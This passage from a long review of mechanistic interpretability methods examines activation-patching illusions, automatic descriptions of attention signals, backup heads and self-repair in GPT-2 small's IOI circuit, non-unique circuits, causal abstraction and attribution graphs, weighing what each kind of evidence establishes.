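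The toy network shows how hard it is to define the illusion. The diagonal direction holds $x/\sqrt{2}$ and affects the output with a weight of $\sqrt{2}$, so it contributes exactly $x$, the same as unit 3. Judged by the arithmetic alone, it carries the input as well as unit 3 does. Makelov and colleagues concede this in a footnote. If the axes of the hidden layer are rotated, the diagonal faithfully carries the input, and the other two become a disconnected and dormant pair. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the stream that bypasses it.

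That is a fair answer if the MLP layer is a natural unit, and treating it as one seems reasonable when the claim is that this particular layer sends the message. The answer is less convincing if the question is only whether the information passes through some combination of activations, since engineers drew the boundary between the layer and the stream. So the dispute depends partly on which units researchers are entitled to treat as senders, as Cao's objection about neurons did.

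Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so the directions are unlikely to be artefacts of simply memorising the training sentences. The experiment with random weights is harder to interpret, because it could support their warning about dormant routes or show that the search can find an effective direction almost anywhere. In either case, a successful patch along an optimised direction isn't enough to identify a message.

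The two sides have not agreed on a definition of the illusion, but the checks in the table don't depend on one. In 2026, Franco and colleagues still cited Makelov and colleagues' paper among the documented weaknesses of patching. Researchers who claim that a component sends a message should at least check whether replacing its whole output has a similar effect, and whether the same part of the proposed direction both varies with the property on ordinary inputs and affects the reader.

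### What an automatic description establishes

The descriptions of ACC++ signals come from language models. The procedure pairs a signal's direction $p$ in the attending token with the direction $q$ in the attended token that the head matches to it most strongly. It then searches a sample of 10,000 texts for pairs of tokens with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = (x_d \cdot p)\,(q \cdot x_s)$$

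One model reads the top 40 examples and writes a short description. A second model receives the description with 20 of these examples and 20 random ones, and judges whether the marked tokens in each example fit it. The signal counts as interpretable if the second model accepts significantly more of the top examples than the random ones, after correcting for the number of signals tested.

The medians imply that, for a typical signal in GPT-2 small, the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top examples and eight or nine of the random ones. Even a gap of 17 to nine would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. For a typical signal in Gemma-2 2B, the judge accepts 16 top examples and about 12 random ones, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The 31% pass rate for Gemma-2 2B is therefore unsurprising. Many descriptions are evidently so broad that they fit random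 text more often than not. Even a description that passes may be loose, and Franco and colleagues say their criterion separates signal from noise but doesn't fully measure how good a description is.

They also call the descriptions "suggestive but not conclusive", partly because a language model does the judging. A more basic problem is that even with a perfect judge, the test would establish only a correlation. It checks whether a description fits the texts where a signal is strong, not whether the reader responds to the signal *because of* the property described.

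*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simpler parts. One part of a query matrix is strongly active on forms of the verb "to be", but on some of those verbs, in phrases such as "The inner product can be written as", it isn't causally important. It affects attention only if an earlier token contains something that a matching part of the key matrix detects. The description "active on forms of 'to be'" may be accurate, but it doesn't specify when the part affects attention or what it must match in an earlier token.

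The ACC++ procedure deals with some of this by scoring both tokens together, but it ignores competing tokens, so a pair can score high and still receive little attention. The score also stays the same if both $p$ and $q$ change sign, so a single-direction signal and its opposite retrieve the same examples. For a signal such as head 8.10's, whose sign determines which name the name mover avoids, the procedure couldn't distinguish between two opposite instructions.

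In the ACC++ study, IOI circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, according to whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. Name mover 9.9 appeared in both groups but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the procedure describes as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, the descriptions are vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

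Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses a different mechanism for each order. The summed signals into the name mover had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. A single position signal with two opposite values would produce that too. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the groups also differed in which components and singular directions they used. But the descriptions don't show how much of the difference is a new message and how much is the same message with the opposite value. Many of the top examples for "second item" come from computer code and formulas, such as the "2" in a list of numbered variables, so applying the description to Kelly requires a further inference.

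In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead of by the order of the names. The researchers also traced IOI sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through a multilingual model, mGPT. The languages shared many components, but the signals were often specific to a language, and the difference between two languages' circuits correlated with the languages' distance in ancestry (.88) and syntax (.83). There were only six pairs of languages, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. The analysis counts a signal as shared only if both circuits use the same link and the same singular direction, so a Spanish and an English signal could count as different even if both carried "this is the second name".

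To test whether a description captures how the model uses a signal, researchers could write the supposed "second item" signal at "Jack" instead of "Kelly" and check whether head 9.9 attends to "Jack". They could also run the model on new sentences, some where the description predicts the signal and others where it predicts none, and check whether removing the signal changes the attention only in the first set. *Talking Heads* came close to the first experiment when it set head 8.10's signal by hand. These experiments take more work than generating descriptions automatically, and they would be hard to run by hand on the 22,223 signals that Franco and colleagues collected from Gemma-2 2B. But a language model that generates a description could also generate a swap that could refute it.

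## Do the roles stay the same when the prompt changes or a component is removed?

Wang and colleagues called head 9.9 a "name mover" because of what it does on sentences about two people and a gift, in a model with every other part intact. The label sounds permanent, and it is easy to repeat without mentioning either condition. If the role is lasting, the head should do much the same thing on other prompts, and the model should be clearly worse at choosing names when the head is removed.

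### Removing the name movers

When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model got only slightly worse. The logit difference on their IOI sentences fell from 2.57 to 2.29.

The circuit's eight backup heads compensated for much of the loss. Their direct contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The backups already contributed in the intact model, where 0.57 was more than a fifth of the logit difference, although the paper calls them dormant.

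To check that the backups caused the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to change. That is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had grown, perhaps because other components made up some of the loss.

The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues ranked every remaining head by how much more its removal mattered once the name movers were gone, and a backup head outranked another head 94% of the time. To test whether general damage to the model would produce the same response, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effects of removing them. When they removed one of those sets, the backups outranked other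 heads only about 40% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The same ranking is much less informative in tests that removed name movers, S-Inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads. It agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only .12, where 1 would be perfect.

### Repair without a replacement

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the answer's logit. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.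 Some of this came from attention layers that now contributed more, and the rest from MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less.

This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Dropout therefore can't explain the model's repair, although Wang and colleagues had guessed that it produces backup heads. The purpose of the repair is also unclear, because the model never loses a layer in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break a component by accident and so favor models that can work without it.

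Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models running on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They call this self-repair, and they found it for many late heads across several families of models. The amount varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

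Much of this repair happens without another component taking over the removed head's role. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this alone restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. Other repair comes from neurons that erase part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron's subtraction disappears too. The neurons responsible also change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

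Normalisation doesn't explain the IOI backups, though. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, their method picked out the backup heads even more reliably.

### Two writers with one signal

Suppose writer A adds 1 along some direction of the stream whenever a name repeats, and a reader responds fully to any total of 1 or more along that direction. A second writer, B, could protect the model against losing A in at least three ways. B could be a duplicate, which also writes 1 whenever a name repeats; a switch, which writes 1 only when A writes nothing; or a counterweight, which writes 1 minus whatever A writes. The table shows what B writes when a name repeats.

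| What A writes | B as a duplicate | B as a switch | B as a counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 (removed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all three cases the reader responds fully if only A or only B is removed, but doesn't respond if both are. A researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they carry the entire signal.

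If removing a component changes nothing, this therefore shows only that the model behaves the same without it while everything else is in place. Kadem and Zheng point out that Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) influential criteria for faithful explanations rest on the assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. Removing components jointly would solve the problem if researchers knew which ones to remove. GPT-2 small has only 10,296 pairs of heads, but the name movers and their backups form a set of eleven, and there are more than nine quadrillion sets of that size. Gong and colleagues' method avoids this search only because somebody first specifies which heads are the name movers.

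Changing A's message can reveal its effect on the reader even when removing A does not. If A writes −1 instead of 1, the duplicate still writes 1, so the total is 0 and the reader stops responding. With the counterweight instead of the duplicate, this test fails too, because the counterweight now writes 2, the total is 1, and the reader still responds.

Removal also can't distinguish a switch from a counterweight, since the two differ only in the middle row. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the middle row, in effect. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two core neurons in each model that carry about half of its preference for the right verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values towards their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer.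 At each step they measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. The contribution $E$ of most components followed a nearly straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when they have the values from the matched statement. If the slope $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the core contributes less, like a counterweight. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted two further doses fairly well, which would not happen if the components switched suddenly. But those two doses lay between the fitted ones, so a smooth curve might also have passed the test.

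Ahmad and colleagues conclude that "compensation is a standing coefficient". On this view, when a researcher removes the core, a counterweight responds to its changed input by the same rule as before. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. But on the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The result also fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' response grew as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers.

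### One head on different prompts

Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI backup heads also move names on more general text, without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the name movers' usual residual stream input, the backup heads began moving names too. So backup heads and name movers may be much the same kind of component. The name movers are in earlier layers, and on IOI sentences they tend to move the name first.

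Another IOI label turned out to be too narrow. Head 10.7 is one of the two heads in the circuit that make the right name less likely. McDougall and colleagues (2023) explained this behaviour as copy suppression. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, the head lowers the score of whatever token the model is currently predicting, which on an IOI sentence is usually the right name. Without the name movers, the head has less to suppress, which explains part of the repair. The head applies the same rule throughout, so its IOI label describes only the effect of that rule on IOI sentences.

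Evidence about whole circuits is mixed. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found that a larger GPT-2 model uses mostly the same heads for IOI and for a rather different task about the colours of objects. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of a single task can share few links and work poorly on each other's examples. The paper therefore proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them and finding a circuit for each group.

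*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) sorts all the heads of four Llama 3 models by how they affect a task. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and adjusts the gates so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible. It does this twice, once with a slight pressure on every gate towards 1 and once towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high both times, interfering if its gate stays low both times, and irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure.

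The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds for each model and task. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but few had the same role every time. On syntax questions, no model had more than 1.5% of its heads facilitating in all ten runs, compared with 18% to 38% for maths.

Duplicate writers would produce some of this instability. Under pressure towards 0, the method needs to keep only one of them, and chance could decide which one it keeps and which counts as irrelevant in a given run. But duplicates don't explain why many heads helped in one run and interfered in another. On syntax in the smallest model, 72% of heads were facilitating in at least one run and 57% were interfering in at least one, so at least 29% did both. A head that corrects an overshoot might behave like this, because it helps only if the components that cause the overshoot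 are still active.

Each seed produces a different thinned-out version of the model, so a head works alongside different components in each. The runs therefore don't show that a head changes its role in the intact model, where every gate is 1.

A variant of the method gives clearer evidence about prompts. Nam and colleagues fitted gates on five simple tasks to preserve the model's performance when the prompt gave examples and destroy it when the prompt gave an instruction. They then applied these gates to a sixth task, turning singular words into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Some heads evidently matter for working out the task from one kind of prompt but hardly matter for the other. The separation was less clean in reverse. Gates fitted to preserve performance with instructions still reduced accuracy with an instruction from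 98% to 21%.

### Several circuits for one task

The two-writer example also shows that circuits with different senders can pass the same test. If B is a duplicate, a circuit of A and the reader and a circuit of B and the reader are both perfectly faithful, though neither would pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that even small networks on simple tasks can have several mechanistic explanations for the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do IOI on their own, with every link outside the circuit set to zero. After finding one, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its links. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 links, and both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They shared only 96 links. The paper calls this overlap close to chance, although two random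 sets of those sizes would share about 46.

The circuits from 20 such searches used 7,382 different links in total, but only 11 links appeared in every circuit. The paper explains mathematically that a model has so many possible subsets of links that many of them add up to nearly the same output, and any of these will work if the right answer has some margin over the alternatives. It concludes that a circuit is one of many valid ways to perform a task.

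But when the researchers tested the 11 shared links by themselves, the model got more than 90% of the sentences right. The 20 circuits may differ in thousands of links, but the ones they share are enough for most of the task.

They reduced the shared part further, to three links that still got 86.7% right. These links run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the only attention head in this circuit, and it normally works against the right name. It probably helps here because nothing reaches its queries or keys, so it must attend equally to every token. The head lowers the score of the tokens it attends to, so it lowers the score of "John", which occurs twice in the sentence, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once.

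If that is right, the three-link circuit gets the answer by a method that the intact model doesn't use, since in the intact model head 10.7 attends selectively and lowers the score of the *right* name. The circuit passes because the test measures only which of two names scores higher. The paper itself contains evidence that circuits vary less under a stricter test. Using another search method, the researchers compared circuits from different random seeds. The least similar pair had an overlap of 6% when the circuits only had to get the answer right, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, which is still well short of a unique circuit.

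The paper distinguishes its circuits from backups on the grounds that they are all active in normal operation. Running each circuit alone can't establish this, because it only shows what the circuit can do with the rest of the model silenced. When the researchers cut links in the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher after they cut any one of the three core links, but fell to about 31% after they cut any two. Duplicate writers can't explain this result, although it resembles the two-writer pattern. The links lie one after another on a single route, so cutting any one of them should already block that route.

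### A conditional role or a shared one?

Researchers can correct a label like "name mover head" in two ways. They can keep the label but specify the prompts on which the head moves names and the other components that must be intact. Or they can assign the role to a group of components, or to a subspace those components share, and treat the label on the single head as a mistake.

Several findings suggest that role labels should state the conditions under which they apply. The backup heads move names on some texts but do so much less on IOI sentences. Nam and colleagues found heads that matter for instructions but not for examples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, the search couldn't find a good circuit for the whole IOI task without the three core links. It did find good circuits without them when the researchers searched separately on sentences where the right name comes first and sentences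 where it comes second. Different circuits can evidently handle the two name orders, which fits the earlier finding that head 9.9 receives different signals in each.

The joint removals suggest that these roles belong to groups of heads rather than individual ones. GPT-2 small still prefers the right name after losing all three name movers, so at least eleven heads share the job of moving names. Similarly, the 30-head community identified from the weights matters more for copying than its five induction heads do alone. In such cases the message can have a definite location even if the sender doesn't. For example, the direction that raises the logit for "Mary" is the same whichever head writes along it.

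A role assigned to a group can still be unreliable, because researchers have to decide which components belong to the group, and 20 searches gave 20 different answers for IOI. Some roles also aren't widely shared. Ahmad and colleagues found that a single neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct accounts for 53% of the preference for the right verdict. Labeling that neuron's whole MLP layer, or any larger group, would be too coarse.

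Much of the disagreement comes from using one label for two claims. "Head 10.7 lowers the score of the token the model is about to predict" describes how the head responds to its input. "The model needs this head for IOI" describes how much the answer depends on the head, which can change when someone alters another component. In the two-writer example, the duplicate A writes 1 whenever a name repeats, whether or not B is there, but the reader depends on A only when B is gone. A group of components can be necessary even when no single member is, so claims about what the model needs often apply to groups. Claims about how a component responds can apply to a single head or neuron, and researchers can test them by predicting its output from what it reads, on new prompts and with other components removed. The label "copy suppression head" makes a claim about response and could fail such a test,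 while "backup head" mostly records what happened when researchers removed three other heads.

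## When is a description in terms of messages true of the model, and when is it only useful?

A label such as "copy suppression head" could fail a test, but even if it passed every test, someone could still hold that "sender" and "message" are only handy names for patterns in a transformer's matrices and sums. The theory of causal abstraction offers the most exact standard for deciding when a description in these terms is true. It treats the description as a small causal model, and counts it as true of a network if the two respond alike to matching changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a common language for activation patching, path patching, circuit analysis and several other methods.

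### Two models that respond alike

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes its main example from psychology. A child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of circles matches a pair of stars because the objects in each pair are identical. A circle with a square also matches a star with a moon, because the objects in each pair differ.

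One way to solve this is to check whether the first pair is the same (call the result $B_1$), check whether the second pair is the same ($B_2$), and then compare the results. To test whether a network works this way, we need a map from its activations to $B_1$ and $B_2$. In a small hand-built network from the paper, one hidden unit holds the first input minus the second and another holds the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. The two units are equal only when the inputs are equal, so the map assigns "same" when the units are equal.

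Researchers can test the proposed account with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction about the output. They first run the network on two circles and two stars, for which the answer is yes. They then run it on a circle with a square and a star with a moon, for which the answer is also yes, and copy the two hidden units' values from this second run into the first. If the account is right, the network now compares "different" with "same", so it should answer no. Neither run gives that answer by itself, so the prediction is unlikely to come true by accident.

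In general, let $L$ be the network, $H$ the proposed account, $i$ a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ the matching change to the account. If $\tau$ translates the network's states into the account's, the account is true of the network when

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change $i$ that the map covers. We should get the same result whether we change the network and then translate, or translate and then change the account. Large models rarely fit any account exactly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on them as aiming for approximate causal abstraction. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which the network gives the answer that the account predicts.

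### The induction pair as an algorithm

The textbook story about the induction pair fits this form easily. For a text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it comes to

$$T_j = t_{j-1}, \qquad J = \{\,j : T_j = t_n\,\}, \qquad \text{prediction} = t_j \ \text{for } j \in J$$

The trace $T_j$ corresponds to what the previous-token head writes at position $j$, $J$ corresponds to the positions where the induction head attends, and the prediction corresponds to the token whose logit it raises. In "The cat sat. The dog ran. The cat", only "sat" has the trace "cat", so the account predicts "sat". Each row of the table describes a swap on this text.

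| Swap | What the account predicts | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the traces at "sat" and "ran" | The head attends to "ran", and "ran" becomes more likely | The head doesn't choose by these traces, or other components supply the same information |
| Replace the trace at "sat" with the one at "slept" in "My cat slept" | No change | The trace contains more than the preceding token, and the head uses the rest |
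| Write a "cat" trace at the first full stop as well | The head divides its attention between "sat" and the full stop | A matching trace isn't enough to attract the head |
| At the final "cat", replace what early heads wrote with what they write at "cat" in another text | No change | The model uses the other version of the circuit, in which an early head records where the token last appeared |

The first swap is the most informative because the account predicts a particular wrong answer for it. Deleting the trace at "sat" would tell a researcher less, since almost any account on which the trace matters would predict failure. The last row separates the two versions of the circuit, which give the same predictions unless a researcher interferes with what one head wrote.

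In GPT-2 small, the first swap might well refute the account if applied only to head 4.11. Removing that head reduces the model's copying by about 2%, so other components probably write much the same trace. Swapping everything in the relevant subspace, whichever heads wrote it, could still give the predicted result. The statement "a trace of the preceding token determines where the induction heads attend" could then be true even if "head 4.11 tells them where to attend" is false. We also shouldn't expect a perfect score, since the textbook paths explained less than a third of the induction heads' effect even in a two-layer model.

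### Almost any algorithm fits almost any network

These swaps depend on a map of which activations count as the trace. Neurons are often the wrong units for such a map. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with two pairs, in which no group of neurons corresponded to "the first pair is the same", but a group of rotated axes did. They therefore define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, and leave open which class to permit.

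Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if we permit everything. They prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
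- The network has enough neurons, in layers that suit the order of the algorithm's steps, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The researchers think these assumptions are reasonable, though they note that the third may fail in theory. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers with random starting weights.

A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues helps show how a map can do this. The circuit stores two values, $D_1$ and $D_2$. $D_1$ records whether the objects in the first pair match, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. $D_2$ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in a single step. We can relabel these values so that $B_1$ is $D_1$, and $B_2$ is 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. On every input, $B_2$ records whether the objects in the second pair match, so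 the circuit seems to compute two relations and compare them. The table starts from an input in which both pairs match.

| What the researcher does | $D_1$ | $D_2$ (the answer) | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sets $D_1$ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets $B_1$ to 0 and keeps $B_2$ at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row the answer changes from yes to no, as the two-step account predicts, but only because keeping $B_2$ at 1 forces $D_2$ to 0, so the researcher who meant to alter a message has overwritten the answer. The second row shows that $D_1$ by itself has no effect. The relabelling has therefore made a value that no later step uses look like one that a later step depends on. No rotation of $D_1$ and $D_2$ could create this false appearance, because moving $D_1$ from 1 to 0 would have to lower the answer on some inputs and raise it on others, while a swap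 along fixed directions shifts the answer the same way every time.

Sutter and colleagues' proof works on a larger scale. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can in effect identify the input, compute what the algorithm would compute, and pick an activation that leads to the required output. They call this a form of extreme overfitting.

This also happens in practice. The paper's experiments compared maps that use single neurons, maps that rotate the activations, and non-linear maps built as a small reversible network. On the task with two pairs, the most flexible maps scored over 80% on a network with random weights. Rotations had suggested that the relevant variables become hard to find in the third layer, but that pattern disappeared with non-linear maps. A claim about *where* a message is can therefore also depend on the map.

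For the IOI task, they tested an algorithm with one inner variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. This is close to the position signal that the S-Inhibition heads seem to write. In Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, the non-linear maps scored 100%. They scored lower on the two smallest models after full training, although these never learn the task either. (The researchers suspect that late training makes these models' activations harder for the map to use.)

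### Restricting the map

An obvious remedy is to permit only linear maps. Pythia-410M starts to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Rotations, which are linear, followed the model's performance more closely and came near 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues take this as a hint in favour of linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so they too may partly learn the answer from their own training.

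For attention heads, a better reason than that hint is that they read the stream linearly, so they can't pick out a message that only a non-linear map can find. This argument is less convincing for MLP layers, whose many neurons can respond jointly to a non-linear pattern.

Another remedy is to test the map on new material. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map for IOI did badly when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. It had learned something about the training names rather than how the model handles names in general. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to permit. A third check, which takes little extra work, is to fit the same kind of map to a model with random weights and distrust any result that comes out equally well there.

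None of this affects experiments that don't use a learned map, such as those in which Wang and colleagues swapped the entire outputs of the S-Inhibition heads. The theorem is a much greater concern for studies that search for the subspace and test it on similar prompts.

### What each kind of evidence licenses

Even with a sensible map, researchers can easily overstate a result. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Correlations are on the first rung, average effects of interventions on the second, and statements about what would have happened in a particular case on the third. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

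Patching head 9.6, one of their examples, can show that changing the head changes the model's answers on the tested sentences. It can't show that the head is the only mechanism for IOI, since other routes may exist. It also can't show that the result holds for other sentences. The table applies the ladder to a head that supposedly sends a name mover the position of the repeated name.

| Evidence | What it licenses | What needs more |
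|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the position from the head's output | The output carries the position | The name mover uses it |
| Replacing the output shifts the name mover's attention, on average over test sentences | The output affects the name mover on such sentences | This head is the only sender, or does the same in other texts |
| Correcting the output on one sentence removes a mistake | The output made the difference on that sentence | It explains the model's mistakes in general |

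Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned each claim a rung for its method and a rung for its wording. Seven language models, including Claude, then repeated the classification. In 53.5% of claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count against a paper.

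The result depends heavily on the coding rules. The rules put "encodes", "represents" and "stores" on the third rung automatically, even when a paper uses "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode the property. The models' agreement about the wording was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues say they are measuring how a reader could misunderstand a claim, and that the study doesn't show that the findings are unreliable. Their examples of risky verbs don't include "sends" or "tells", but those two verbs seem at least as easy to misread as "encodes".

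The paper may be too strict about the third rung. It argues that statements about a single case need a model of the hidden factors at work in that case, and that patching doesn't supply one. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, because nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it. But the prompt and the weights fully determine a transformer's logits, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened.

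Two difficulties remain. First, the researcher has to say what else stays fixed, because ordinary patching and path patching give different answers. Second, the claim may be about what an activation means. "The model would have been right if it had known who gave the drink" doesn't specify any one change to the activations, so rerunning the prompt can't settle it unless the researcher has mapped its terms to activations. Joshi and colleagues' open questions include when patching a transformer amounts to reasoning about a single case.

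### Labels that are true of a substitute

A label in an attribution graph directly describes a substitute for the language model being studied. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced these graphs to show how a language model computes its output on one prompt. To draw them, the researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

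The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors for the prompt being studied. *Paper of the Day*, a short summary of the method, explains that this makes every interaction between features linear, so the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for the method, calculates the direct effect of every active feature, input token and "error node" on every later feature and on the output. Error nodes stand for the part of the original layers' output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

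An arrow from feature A to feature B is therefore true of the substitute by construction, but the original may work differently. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of reading notes on the paper, reports that the model with the largest substitute agreed with the original about the most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. Adding the error nodes makes up the difference on a given prompt, but nobody knows what they represent, so a graph explains little when they account for much of the output.

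The design of the substitute creates two further risks for anyone who reads the arrows as messages. One feature can write directly to ten later layers, while in the original each layer might pass the information to the next, or work it out afresh. The graph would then show a single sender with many readers where the model has a relay. Freezing attention has a worse consequence, because it hides the link between the previous-token head and the induction head. The graph has no arrow for the best-known exchange between two heads. (Lindsey's method for breaking down attention in such graphs addresses this gap.)

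Researchers can check a graph by intervening on the original model. For example, a graph might show features for "Texas" and "capital" both raising the logit for "Austin". A researcher could subtract the "Texas" feature's output from the original model's residual stream, add the output of a "California" feature, and see whether the model now outputs "Sacramento". *circuit-tracer* supports such interventions, which are swaps in the sense of causal abstraction, with the graph as the proposed account.

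If the model outputs "Sacramento", the graph has correctly described how the answer depends on the state, but it could still be wrong about the steps in between. To test an arrow in the middle of the graph, the researcher would also have to check that the intermediate features in the original model change as the graph predicts. "This feature sends information to that one" describes the original model only to the extent that such checks succeed.

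### Discovered, chosen or merely handy

On one view, researchers discover mechanisms, and a label is right if it identifies one. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argued in 2025 that neural networks contain implicit explanations and that researchers can extract them. Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats internal mechanisms as evidence about what kinds of understanding a model has, which would be strange if the mechanisms were only a way of talking.

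Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption, often made as part of this view, that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts. A biologist can study an organ, its cells or the molecules in a cell, and no single level is the real mechanism. They argue that the same is true of neural networks, and that the best level depends on the researcher's purpose. In their view, researchers should judge a breakdown by whether it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, not by whether it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

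Researchers have some choice over whether to describe head 4.11, a group of heads or a subspace, but some descriptions are still better than others. Once a researcher has chosen the subspace, whether swapping the traces moves the induction head's attention to "ran" is a fact about the model. Williams and colleagues themselves say that interpretability work should show that the parts it names play well-defined causal roles in what the model does.

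Others go further and judge interpretability work mainly by what people can do with it. In a 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for larger safety problems and have results it can check. The team also advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when these fail. Nanda defended the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

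This is advice about how to do research, and it allows that labels can be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose 2025 work Williams and colleagues discuss, take a similar attitude to the label "belief". They propose criteria for saying that a language model has beliefs, and suggest that the more fully a representation meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. One could treat the label "message" the same way.

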